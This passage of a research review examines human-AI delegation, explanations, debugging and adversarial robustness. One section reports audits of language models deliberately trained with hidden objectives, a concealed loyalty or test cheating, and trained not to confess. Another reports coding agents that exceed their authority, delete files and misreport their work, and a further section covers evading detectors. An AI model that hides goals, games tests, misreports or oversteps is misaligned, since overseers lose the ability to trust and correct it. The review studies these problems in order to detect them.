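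Another way to reduce over-reliance is to force people to think, for example by making them wait before they see the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such measures made people accept fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so their overall accuracy did not improve. An easy check avoids this trade-off because it shows people which answers are wrong.

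The time needed to check a decision matters most when failures are rare. Suppose that checking one of the inspection robot's decisions takes a minute and always reveals any error, and that an uncaught error wastes an hour. Checking then saves time only if more than one decision in 60 is wrong. If a better display cuts the check to ten seconds, checking saves time if more than one decision in 360 is wrong.

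Mazes suit this approach unusually well because anyone can follow a proposed route and see whether it runs into a wall. When a robot reports "scanner registers an object", the operator cannot check whether the object exists from the message alone, but can do so at a glance if the message appears next to the camera picture.

### What the averages over many experiments show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Teams of people and AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, a difference measured in standard deviations) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly changed these results.

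The relative ability of the two partners made a large difference. When people were better than the AI, the team beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the team fell short of it (g = −0.54). One experiment in the collection used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on both birds and hotel reviews:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
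| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, operators who perform worse than the machine are the least able to judge its answers and most need help with delegation. A nuclear plant could respond by giving its operators better training in the task itself, as well as teaching them how the robot works.

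They suggest that researchers should put less effort into explanations and more into dividing up the work between people and AI. In more than 95% of the systems, a person received the AI's input and made the final decision. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate subtasks to the person and the AI in advance. In those three, the person and the AI together did better on average than the better of the two alone (g = 0.22), but with so few results the gain was not statistically significant.

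The finding on explanations is good evidence against expecting just any explanation to help, but weaker evidence against explanations that make errors easy to check, because it averages over good and bad designs. The results varied enormously between experiments, and there were too few experiments to test whether explanations help with only some types of AI.

In a newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, the type that writes text or creates images. Teams of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, teams did worse than the better partner (g = −0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002). So was dividing up the work (p = 0.005), which was also associated with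 better results relative to the stronger partner (p = 0.031).

The result for explanations does not show that people became better at recognising errors. Someone who follows a superior AI more often will outperform someone working alone, even if the explanation doesn't help them find the AI's mistakes. The researchers also tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from those without in other ways. They call these comparisons exploratory and want controlled experiments to test them.

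### Confidence scores and track records

If an explanation has to help people tell an AI's correct answers from its mistakes, a designer should ask whether a simpler display would do the same. A confidence score could have helped with the beer reviews. The AI got 8 of the 50 reviews wrong, and 7 of these were among the 25 on which it was less confident. It was therefore right on 96% of the more confident half and 72% of the other half.

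A participant could have accepted the AI's answer on the confident half of the reviews and ignored it on the rest. If they judged the rest alone with the usual 82% accuracy, they would have been right on about 89% of all reviews, which matches the score of the group that saw confidence without explanations. This assumes that people were equally good at both halves, so the estimate may be too high if the reviews that were difficult for the AI were also difficult for people.

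Every group with help saw confidence scores, so the experiment cannot show whether the scores caused the improvement. These explanations added nothing to a confidence score, but they might still be useful without one. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant benefit from showing confidence either.

Confidence scores also need correcting before they are useful. The AI's original scores were a poor guide to its accuracy, so Bansal and colleagues corrected them using further reviews of the same kind. Such a correction may fail in unfamiliar conditions. If engineers adjusted the robot's confidence using only dry floors, it could report 95% confidence that a reflection on a wet floor is an obstacle. Even in the experiment, one of the eight errors had a high confidence score, so a person relying on the score would have missed it.

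A record of past reliability does not depend on the machine's own estimate. Lyons cites a 2009 study by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands as evidence that telling people how reliable a system is helps them calibrate their trust. But the record has to be specific. In the invented example, an operator who knows only that the robot is right 82% of the time and they are right 75% of the time should never take over. If the operator knows that the robot is right on 90% of routine cases and 50% of unusual ones, they should take over all the unusual ones, which raises overall accuracy to 87%.

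Collecting a specific record takes time. If the robot has decided correctly in ten of 20 unusual cases, its true accuracy could still plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Someone also has to define which cases count as unusual and recognise them when they occur. A software update can make the old record worthless. Larwood and colleagues suggest a warning when the machine reaches the edge of the conditions it was designed for, but note that this edge can be difficult to detect.

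An explanation has an advantage when the operator knows something the machine does not, as in the experiments with unmanned vehicles. No confidence score or track record would show that a worker has just opened a passage the robot believes is closed. An explanation is more useful for one-off problems like this, but when failures follow a known pattern, a confidence score or track record probably takes less effort to use.

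### Who may switch the level of autonomy

In the experiments on advice, the machine waited while a person decided about each case. A moving robot keeps moving while a person decides, so its designers also have to choose who may change its level of autonomy. Under human initiative, only the operator may switch between driving by hand and letting the robot drive. Under robot initiative, only the software may switch. Under mixed initiative, both may switch, and each can overrule the other.

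Under mixed initiative, the robot can take over if its operator is busy or the radio link fails, so this approach seems the most robust. However, *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* shows in detail how such a system can go wrong. In that study, operators sometimes struggled with the robot for control.

The software in that study compares the robot's speed with the speed that an ideal planner would reach on the way to the same goal. It then smooths the shortfall over time, so that a short pause does not trigger a switch:

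E(t) = 0.06·e(t) + 0.94·E(t − 1)

Here e(t) is the current shortfall and E(t) is the smoothed one. In the first version, the software changed who was driving whenever E exceeded 0.07 metres per second. If the shortfall jumped from zero to 0.1 metres per second and stayed there, the switch happened after 20 updates. The researchers had chosen these values to reproduce the switches that operators made in an earlier experiment. The software still switched far too often, so they built a second version with less abrupt thresholds. This version also did not switch while the robot was reversing, because they assumed the driver was trying to get out of a tight spot.

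Sixteen people tried the second version by driving a simulated robot through an arena. False sensor readings disturbed the robot in one area, and a puzzle distracted the drivers in another. They took an average of 374 seconds with mixed initiative, 392 with robot initiative and 418 with human initiative. But the human-initiative runs came from an experiment seven months earlier, so practice may account for some of the difference.

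Twelve people then searched a real building for stuffed animals, which stood in for victims, and hazard signs. This time each person tried every mode, in varying order:

| Mode | Average time | Average number of switches |
|---|---|---|
| Driving by hand only | 366 seconds | n/a |
| Mixed initiative | 350 seconds | 15.1 |
| Human initiative | 328 seconds | 9.1 |

Human initiative was significantly faster than driving by hand. Mixed initiative did not differ significantly from either. People also tended to take longer when the software made more switches, either because the switches slowed them down or because the software intervened more when they were already slow.

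The conflicts arose because the software had no information about the operator's goal. Its own goal was to reach the centre of each room, but some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it. The software registered a lack of progress and switched to autonomous driving, and the operator switched back. Both switches were sensible given the different goals.

The robot announced each switch with an alarm, a spoken message and an on-screen notice of the new mode. The researchers suggest that it should also give its reasons, but they did not test this. A message such as "taking over because the robot is not approaching the room's centre" would let the operator see the misunderstanding. But the operator also needs a way to reply "I am reading the sign", or the software will take over again a few seconds later. The researchers therefore also propose letting the operator and the software negotiate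 a switch, and having the software predict the operator's intentions.

Another approach leaves the choice to the operator and shows them when the robot is in trouble. In *Robot Health Indicator*, Ramesh, Englund and colleagues (2023) borrowed the health bar from video games. The bar goes from green through amber to red as obstacles, rough ground or sensor noise reduces the robot's performance. Eight people drove a simulated robot with and without the bar while also comparing rotated objects.

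When the robot was in poor condition, operators drove it by hand 65% of the time with the bar and 45% of the time without it (p = 0.02). When the robot was in good condition, the figures were roughly 24% and 21%, estimated from the published averages. Operators therefore seem to have taken over mainly when intervention was needed, as good delegation requires.

This did not make the team faster, as both groups of runs averaged about 175 seconds. With the bar, operators were also less accurate at comparing objects (90%, compared with 95% without it), perhaps because they had one more thing to watch. All of these results are tentative because the study had only eight participants. It is also unclear whether the total time spent driving by hand changed, because Ramesh and colleagues report no significant difference in their text but a significant one in their results table.

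The bar showed that something was wrong but not what. One participant found amber confusing because it didn't suggest which mode to use, and three thought the colour sometimes failed to match the robot's condition. When the researchers showed participants three versions with increasing detail, six of the eight rated more detail as at least as good for understanding why to switch. Participants disagreed about which version was best for knowing when to switch. For the inspection robot, a red light might be enough to make the operator look up, but not enough for them to decide how to respond.

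A robot can also avoid abrupt handovers by asking for smaller decisions. In *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, Verhagen (2026) designed a firefighting robot that proposes its next intermediate destination, explains the choice and then drives there by itself. In his simulations, he found first signs that people judge an agent's trustworthiness more accurately when they act jointly with it, which operators who hand over everything for a month rarely do.

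### Delegating to software agents

One software agent may correct a text, plan a trip and describe a photograph in the same conversation, but with very different accuracy at each task. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested whether people judge these abilities separately. In 7,200 trials, 240 participants used a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. They estimated its accuracy and decided each time whether to accept its answer or act on their own.

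Participants carried some of their beliefs about the AI from one task to the next. If their estimate of its accuracy was 10 percentage points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. They then revised that estimate as they saw the AI's answers, but only about half as fast as they would have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. Whether they delegated depended mainly on how accurate they believed the AI was. Among people with the same beliefs about the AI, those who were more confident in themselves delegated less.

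The invented robot shows how slow learning can cause over-reliance. Suppose an operator believes from routine work that the robot is right 90% of the time, and weights this belief as heavily as ten observed cases. The robot then gets five of ten unusual cases right. Bayes' rule lowers the estimate to (9 + 5) / 20 = 70%, which is below the operator's own accuracy of 75%, so the operator should take over. An operator who lowers the estimate only half as far, to 80%, continues to delegate.

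The experiment used scripted AI answers and did not test explanations. It suggests, though, that agents with several tasks should show their accuracy for each one separately, since users will otherwise generalize too widely from their experience and be slow to correct the mistake. Biswas and colleagues also cite work by Richardson and co-authors in which one poorly performing algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones.

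Agents that carry out long tasks create a further difficulty because the user also hands over the choice of method. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts about such agents, mostly from communities focused on programming or on running language models. In 4,367 of the posts, they found 6,623 cases where an agent did not behave as the user expected, not counting tasks that were simply too hard for it. They sorted these failures into 23 categories. Agents exceeded their authority, misreported what they had done, or used up time and money without making progress.

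The accuracy scores in the delegation calculation would miss many of these failures. An agent can fix a program correctly and still delete a file it had no permission to touch. Mittal and colleagues mention research by Pochampally and co-authors in which users regretted delegating a task after an agent overstepped its limits, even when they rated the result successful.

The team also presented concrete scenarios to 73 experienced users, who thought the most severe failures would be the hardest to notice. Those who had experienced a type of failure thought it easier to notice than those who only considered it plausible. Participants gave only opinions and did not have to detect any failures, so the study does not measure how often users miss them.

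If these opinions are right, users will tend to take back the wrong tasks, interrupting an agent over a visible nuisance and leaving it alone while it does something worse. Watching every step isn't a solution for many users either. One Reddit user complained that babysitting an agent took several times as long as doing the work without one.

Running without progress was one of the failures participants had experienced most often, but it was also one of the least studied. Users can catch it without an explanation of the agent's reasoning. A spending limit, or an alert after an hour without a completed step, would bring the user back in time to decide whether the agent should continue.

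## Correcting the design: debugging and accident investigation

An operator who takes the controls at every puddle is working around a flaw in the inspection robot. A developer can remove the flaw from every copy of the robot, but this is slower than repairing a failure during operation. The developer has to find the cue the robot relied on, recognise that it should not matter, change the training data or method, and test the new version in conditions unlike those in training. An explanation can help with the first two steps, but only the test shows whether the change worked.

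*Interpretability requirements*, Ward's guidance from a safety programme at the University of York, adds that developers mostly need to understand a model as a whole, whereas accident investigators need to know why it made one particular decision. It also lists greater robustness among the benefits of interpretability, but cites no evidence for this.

### The classifier that read the caption

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language, was reading his questioners' faces and could not answer when he could not see them. Machine-learning researchers use his name for models that get the right answer from an irrelevant cue.

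The standard example, which also involves horses, comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. In it, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a neural network with an older type of image classifier. Both did very well on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. The researchers used a method that divides a model's output score among the pixels of the image and displays the shares as a heatmap.

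The neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider, while the older classifier's highlighted the lower left corner of the picture. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag there, a small line of text crediting the photograph. Nobody had noticed that these tags appeared mainly on horse pictures. The problem could not be seen in the test score, because the test photographs came from the same collection and had the same tags.

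The heatmap was only a clue, so the researchers checked it by editing the pictures. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the older classifier's confidence in "horse" fell sharply, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

The neural network had a flaw of its own. It recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that software adds to make pictures square, which was mostly plain blue in aeroplane pictures. The researchers had looked through heatmaps for all 20 types of object without noticing this. They found it only when software grouped heatmaps with similar patterns and one group of aeroplane pictures stood out.

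They found a similar shortcut in a program that had learned to play a pinball video game. Its heatmaps did not highlight the flippers, because the program scored without limit by nudging the table. A real pinball machine would have ended the game after a few strong nudges.

These cases show that heatmaps can reveal a cue nobody was looking for, but not how often this happens, because the researchers could report only the cues they found.

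### Planted flaws

One way to measure how often explanations miss flaws is to introduce flaws deliberately. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs using images that showed every bird against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network then classified 97% of the backgrounds correctly with no animal in the picture. Heatmaps from a wide range of methods did highlight the background.

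The heatmaps did worse with other faults. When the researchers mislabeled 10% of the training pictures, the heatmaps for those pictures looked much the same as they did with correct labels. Some methods even produced nearly the same heatmap after the researchers replaced the network's upper layers with random numbers, so a developer could not use those methods to tell a trained network from a partly randomized one.

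The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells software for recognising dog breeds. Participants saw pictures, the model's answers and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend selling the model. They firmly rejected models that gave wrong answers, but mostly because of the answers rather than the heatmaps. For the model that relied on backgrounds, most participants noted that the heatmap highlighted the wrong part of the picture. The model's median rating was 2 or 3, depending on the type of heatmap, and some participants still recommended it.

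A model that relies on an irrelevant cue gives correct answers as long as the cue is present. The researchers caution that people may have relied on the answers because they already knew something about dogs. Someone testing a scanner's output in a nuclear plant might find the answers harder to judge.

In both the horse case and the bamboo forest, anyone who looked at the heatmap could see the cue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* what happens when the user does not know what to look for. They trained models on X-rays and dog pictures after adding a cue to one category: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a slight blur of the background. For example, they added the tag to the hand X-rays of the youngest children. They counted a model as flawed if adding the cue to other pictures moved more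 than 85% of them into that category, and as sound if no cue moved more than 10%.

When a picture contained the tag, heatmaps from the flawed model highlighted it. But heatmaps from a sound model that did not use the tag also tended to highlight it, which would lead a developer to look for a flaw that did not exist. On pictures without the tag, the heatmaps did not clearly show that the model was flawed. The methods had trouble with the blur even when the researchers knew to test for it.

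A further 200 people then rated models for recognising dog breeds, about half of whom had trained a model before. The researchers told one group that the model might rely on an irrelevant cue and told the other nothing. Some participants saw a heatmap. Others saw scores for how much the answer depended on named concepts, or the training pictures that had most influenced it. The table gives the median ratings, where 5 means "definitely" recommend:

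| What participants saw | Sound model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Flawed model, not warned | Flawed model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had the warning and the concept scores rejected the flawed model. Without a warning, the explanations still lowered the flawed model's median rating from 4 to 3, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and a company could easily release a model with that rating. Concept scores are also limited because the user has to name a concept before the method can test for it.

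*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion, arguing that some explanation methods may reveal unknown cues. Its proposed score evaluates the methods themselves, however, rather than whether a person would notice the cue. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that results from such tests might not carry over to real debugging.

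For the inspection robot, this suggests that explanations are best for checking a suspicion. If an engineer has heard operators complain about puddles, they can look for reflections in the heatmaps and will probably find them. Without that hint, they may well look through the same heatmaps and approve the robot.

### Training a model to ignore a cue

Once developers know the cue, they can change the data so that a tag no longer predicts a horse. They might crop the tags out of the horse pictures, or paste tags onto pictures of cars and dogs as well.

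They can also leave the pictures alone and penalise the model for relying on the tag. Adebayo and colleagues mention several such methods, including one that Ross and colleagues published in 2017. In simplified form, training then minimises

Total loss = prediction error + λ · (reliance on marked pixels)²

A person first marks the pixels that should not affect the model's output. During training, the software measures how strongly the output depends on those pixels and penalises that dependence, with the number λ setting the weight of the penalty. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training. If λ is too large, the model may learn to avoid the marked pixels but recognise horses less well.

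Ross and colleagues tested their penalty on handwritten digits with a small grey patch in one corner. In training, the shade of the patch indicated the digit, but in the test it was random. An ordinary network lost much of its accuracy in the test, and the penalty restored most of it. This is a large gain under distribution shift, but the researchers had added the cue themselves, so they knew where it was.

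A developer who tests only on data like the training data may miss the gain. In an invented example, a classifier recognises 98% of horses with a tag and 70% of those without. If a fifth of the horse pictures have a tag, it recognises 75.6% overall. After training with the penalty, it recognises 75% of both types. A developer who looked only at the original test would reject the repair because the overall score fell slightly, even though accuracy rose by five percentage points on photographs without tags, the kind the classifier will be used on.

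A penalty on pixels cannot easily deal with a cue such as blur, which has no clear location in the picture. The penalty also makes the model avoid only the cues that someone has marked. The horse classifier responded to the wooden hurdles at riding events as well as the tags, so it might rely on the hurdles more heavily once the tags were gone. Developers can check for this with the editing test from the horse case, adding and removing each suspected cue and counting how often the answer changes.

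### Looking for hidden flaws in language models

A language model's flaws can be much harder to picture than a tag in a corner. The model might flatter its users, or write programs that pass a test without solving the problem. To measure how well auditors find such flaws, researchers deliberately train the flaws into a model. Some auditors work only with the model's input and output text, while others also use interpretability tools to examine the numbers inside it.

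In an early test by Marks and colleagues (2025), four teams of people examined a model with a hidden objective without knowing what the objective was. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found it. This result is encouraging, but the test covered only one model and can't be repeated with people who already know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent and gave it 56 models to audit. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, and had been further trained not to confess to it. The agent could name ten suspicions, and succeeded if one was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the model's internals. It used a second language model to write the beginnings of many different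 texts, which the audited model then continued.

Interpretability tools helped on the easiest group of models, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the strongest training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with the tools than with chat alone. In a model that cheated on programming tests, one tool correctly picked up signs of programming contests, but the agent didn't draw the right conclusion from them. It asked the model general questions about coding and never found the cheating.

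Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, found a similar result with models trained to hide a fact, such as the user's gender. Reading a model's internals helped an auditor guess the secret, but writing the start of its reply, such as "My secret is", worked better.

Such results leave open whether a tool adds anything to what the model would say about itself. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, separated the two. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule about a few of its features. Some learned to explain the true rule, some a false one, and some received no training in explanation. An AI auditor saw ten decisions by a model and had to predict others:

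| What the auditor saw | No training in explanation | Trained to explain truthfully | Trained to explain falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Decisions and the model's explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Decisions and the best interpretability tool | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

The best tool measured how strongly each feature affected the decision. It added about four to six percentage points whether the model's explanations were true or false, so it is most useful when a developer cannot rely on them. Most of the other tools gave no reliable benefit. They tended to pick up the features the model was reading about, whether or not those features affected the decision. Zhong and colleagues also had an AI agent try 78 ways of improving the auditor over about 25 hours, but this added only another one or two points.

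All these flaws were planted, which may make them too easy to find. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied unexpected behaviour that arose by itself. In one case, a model misread a short piece of code that picks a random number, giving the highest possible result as 9 instead of 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts when the code's two settings were named "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

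They then asked an AI agent to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. None of the three interpretability tools they tested improved the agent's predictions. The tools usually mentioned both the behaviour and the feature that caused it, but a check of one tool found that it stated the link between them in only 0.6% of cases. Karvonen and colleagues think planted flaws are easier to find because the extra training leaves traces, such as a concept that is active inside the model although nothing in the prompt refers to it. When a behaviour arises naturally, the cause is often an ordinary part of the prompt.

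The edits themselves worked well as a debugging method, and a full investigation cost about one or two dollars. They serve the same purpose as cutting out the source tag. A developer could take guesses from any source, including an unreliable explanation, test each with an edit, and keep those that pass. In one published case, a model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. An interpretability tool pointed to training examples in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers, a flaw a developer can correct. Karvonen and colleagues found that a language model could guess this cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

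Editing the prompt cannot settle every question. For example, a developer may want to know whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test, but there may be no way to remove what raised that suspicion without changing the rest of the prompt. Interpretability tools would be most valuable in such cases, but so far there is little reason to rely on them, given the evidence.

### Watching a robot's decisions as it runs

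Some robots are easier to debug because they choose their actions from a plan that a programmer wrote. Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2016), in *Why is my robot behaving like that?*, propose displaying this plan as a diagram whose parts blink whenever the robot uses them. A developer could select a part, trace what led to it, and see the sensor reading that triggered it. Programmers already debug ordinary software similarly, by stepping through it line by line.

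If the inspection robot stopped at a puddle, the part labelled "avoid obstacle" would blink, and the trace would lead back to the laser scanner. The developer would know that the route planner was working properly and could concentrate on the scanner. The display would not show why the scanner registered a reflection as an object. If a neural network controlled the robot's actions directly, there might be no labelled parts to display.

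A robot may use parts of its plan thousands of times a minute, so Theodorou and colleagues recommend a visual display over speech. They also want users to choose the level of detail. Their proposal is plausible, but they did not test whether it helps developers find more faults. The display also helps only if someone is watching when the fault occurs, and most accidents happen when no developer is present.

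### Records for certifiers and investigators

The flight data recorder on Lion Air flight 610 let investigators reconstruct how often the captain had countered MCAS. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) consider a similar recorder essential for autonomous systems. Their paper, *IEEE P7001*, describes the draft of a transparency standard that the engineering association IEEE has since published as IEEE 7001. The standard defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five groups of people, including certifiers and accident investigators.

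Certifiers decide whether a system is safe enough to use. At the lowest level of transparency, they receive a technical specification and documentation of how the maker tested the system. At higher levels, they can receive the source code, the materials needed to repeat the tests, and details of where the training data came from. A certifier with the inspection robot's test records could see that it had been tested only on dry floors and ask for tests on wet ones. Those tests would catch the flaw before release, without an explanation of any single decision.

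For accident investigators, the draft has these levels for robots, each of which includes the ones below it:

| Level | What the investigator gets |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during the accident |
| 2 | A log, with times, of sensor readings, user commands and the robot's movements |
| 3 | The same log in a standard format, with the robot's main decisions |
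| 4 | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Tools for displaying the log |

Suppose the inspection robot backs away from a puddle and hits a trolley. At level 2, the log records that the scanner registered an object ahead, the camera found none, and the wheels reversed. At level 3, the log also records the decision to return to the previous waypoint, but the investigator may still wonder whether the robot turned back because of the scanner or because its battery was low. At level 4, the log includes the reason, "object 40 cm high blocks passage", so the developer knows to correct how the robot interprets its scanner data. The investigator would also have to find out why the robot didn't detect the trolley behind it, and the sensor readings would help with that.

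Not every robot needs so much. Winfield and colleagues settle on level 3 for a fictional hospital vacuum cleaner because it has few behaviours and does not learn. For a fictional talking teddy bear, they add a log at level 2 because a risk assessment found that investigating an accident would be almost impossible without one.

The standard's drafters disagreed about whether a system should interpret its own records, since the interpretation could be wrong. The levels for investigators partly solve this problem by requiring a log that includes reasons to also contain the sensor readings, so an investigator can check the reasons against the readings. But the standard only tests whether a form of transparency is present, so a maker could reach level 4 with a log that nobody reads, which would not make the robot more robust.

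### Better tools and more complicated systems

In their 2020 report *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Andrew Critch and David Krueger raise the objection that engineers may use better inspection tools of any kind to build systems that would otherwise have been too complicated to debug, including some that the tools cannot handle.

A hypothetical example shows how this could cancel the benefit. A company releases a robot once it estimates from trials that about ten flaws remain. Its first robot has 20 flaws, and its engineers find and fix half of them. With better tools, they could find and fix 90% and release the same robot with only two flaws. Instead, the company builds a more capable robot with 100 flaws, fixes 90, and releases that one with ten. Customers get a more capable robot with as many remaining flaws as before, and engineers understand the new system less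 well.

The objection assumes that the difficulty of debugging keeps engineers from building complicated systems. This doesn't seem to be true of language models, which companies release even though auditors often miss their flaws. If companies will build complicated systems anyway, withholding better debugging tools would only leave those systems with more flaws.

The objection has more force where a certifier has to approve each design, as with aircraft, because better tools might lead the certifier to approve a more complicated design. The certifier could respond by planting flaws in an equally complicated copy of the new system and accepting the maker's tools only if they find enough of the flaws. Good results on a simpler robot would not be enough, because average success in the AuditBench experiments ranged from 22% to 51% depending only on how the researchers had trained the models.

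## Attack: explanations as a defence and as a weakness

A broken scanner does not adapt to the people who operate it, but an attacker can search for whatever they overlook. Much of the research on this concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a model gives the wrong output. If a classifier f is right about a picture x, the attacker looks for a change δ that satisfies

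f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and ε is the largest size allowed, usually too small for a person to notice. A common limit is 8/255, which lets the attacker shift every colour value in the picture by about 3% of its range. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes a network that classifies 95% of ordinary test pictures correctly, but none once an attacker can make changes of this size. The paper also notes that any measured accuracy under attack is an upper limit, because a stronger attack may succeed where known ones failed.

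This definition leaves out many real attacks. Reflective tape on the floor of the nuclear plant is a large, visible change, so a scanner that withstands every tiny change could still misread it.

Researchers have suggested that explanations help defend against attacks because a manipulated input may produce an unusual explanation. They have also suggested that a model is harder to fool if it relies on features people recognise.

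### Detecting an attack from its explanation

Suppose an attacker alters the inspection robot's camera image so that the software reports a clear passage where a cable tray lies. If the heatmap highlights blank wall, the operator has a reason to doubt the report. A program could make a similar check, much as the subsystems in Gilpin's vehicle check one another.

But an attacker who knows about the check can look for a change that alters the answer and leaves the explanation looking normal. This is possible in principle because the explanation and the answer can change independently. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017), by Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, shows that two very similar pictures that receive the same answer can receive very different explanations. *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (2020) cites work on hiding adversarial examples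 from interpretation methods.

Other kinds of detectors have a poor record. *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (Noack, Ahern et al., 2019) cites work in which Carlini and Wagner got past ten of them. An explanation-based detector might still make attacks harder, since the attacker would have to fool the model while keeping the explanation looking normal. It would also raise false alarms, because a wet floor can produce an unusual explanation without any attacker.

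### Robust training makes gradients easier to read

The usual way to harden a classifier is adversarial training. Software searches for the most damaging change to each training picture, and the model then learns from the altered picture paired with the correct label.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), by Tsipras and colleagues, reports an unexpected benefit of adversarial training. A model's gradients measure how much its output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and many heatmap methods start from them. Pictures of these gradients look mostly like noise in ordinary networks, but after adversarial training they follow features that people perceive, such as edges.

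Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, found the same in robust networks more generally. They measured how well the gradient lines up with the picture itself, and showed that the link to robustness is exact for linear models. Suppose a model multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "horse" if the sum w·x is positive. Its gradient is then w for every picture, and the smallest change that flips the answer has the length

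|w·x| / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖ · |cos θ|

where θ is the angle between the picture and the gradient. For pictures of equal length ‖x‖, better alignment means that the attacker needs a larger change. Robustness and alignment are the same quantity here, so neither causes the other. In the networks that Etmann and colleagues tested, the link was weaker the less linear the network was.

This evidence doesn't show that making a model interpretable makes it robust. Adversarial training may produce both interpretability and robustness by discouraging the model from using patterns that people cannot see. More robustness also doesn't always bring clearer gradients. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023), by Srinivas and co-authors, reports that gradients match natural image structure best at an intermediate level of robustness. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review, says that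 "human-aligned" gradients still need a rigorous definition.

### Training for readable gradients

To test the reverse direction, researchers have to train a model to have interpretable gradients and then attack it. Noack and colleagues did this with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. They extracted gradient maps from an adversarially trained network and smoothed them to remove noise. They then trained new networks on unaltered pictures, rewarding gradients that were small and pointed in the same direction as the maps. For comparison, they also used maps with scrambled pixels and maps from an ordinary network. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 pictures that each network classified correctly:

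| Training | No attack | Changes up to 4/255 | Changes up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Penalty on large gradients only | 85.4% | 32.3% | 2.5% |
| Scrambled maps | 85.7% | 29.2% | 1.9% |
| Maps from an ordinary network | 84.4% | 28.0% | 1.8% |
| Maps from a robust network | 85.7% | 46.6% | 14.3% |
| Adversarial training | 90.3% | 59.4% | 25.4% |

Even the scrambled maps raised accuracy under the weaker attack from under 1% to 29%, so much of the benefit seems to come from keeping gradients small. Meaningful maps added another 17 percentage points, but they came from a network that was already robust, and some of that robustness may have carried over to the new network.

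Noack and colleagues argue that the maps' readability also matters. Smoothing makes the maps easier for people to read, and it raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 40% to 47%. On the digits, the new network withstood some strong attacks better than the network that had supplied its maps (41% compared with 32% in one case). These results are some evidence for their view, although smoothing may also have helped by making the maps easier to learn from.

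*On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also reports gains on four image collections, and the gains were larger with finer maps. However, its method uses the maps to imitate adversarial training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of interpretability either.

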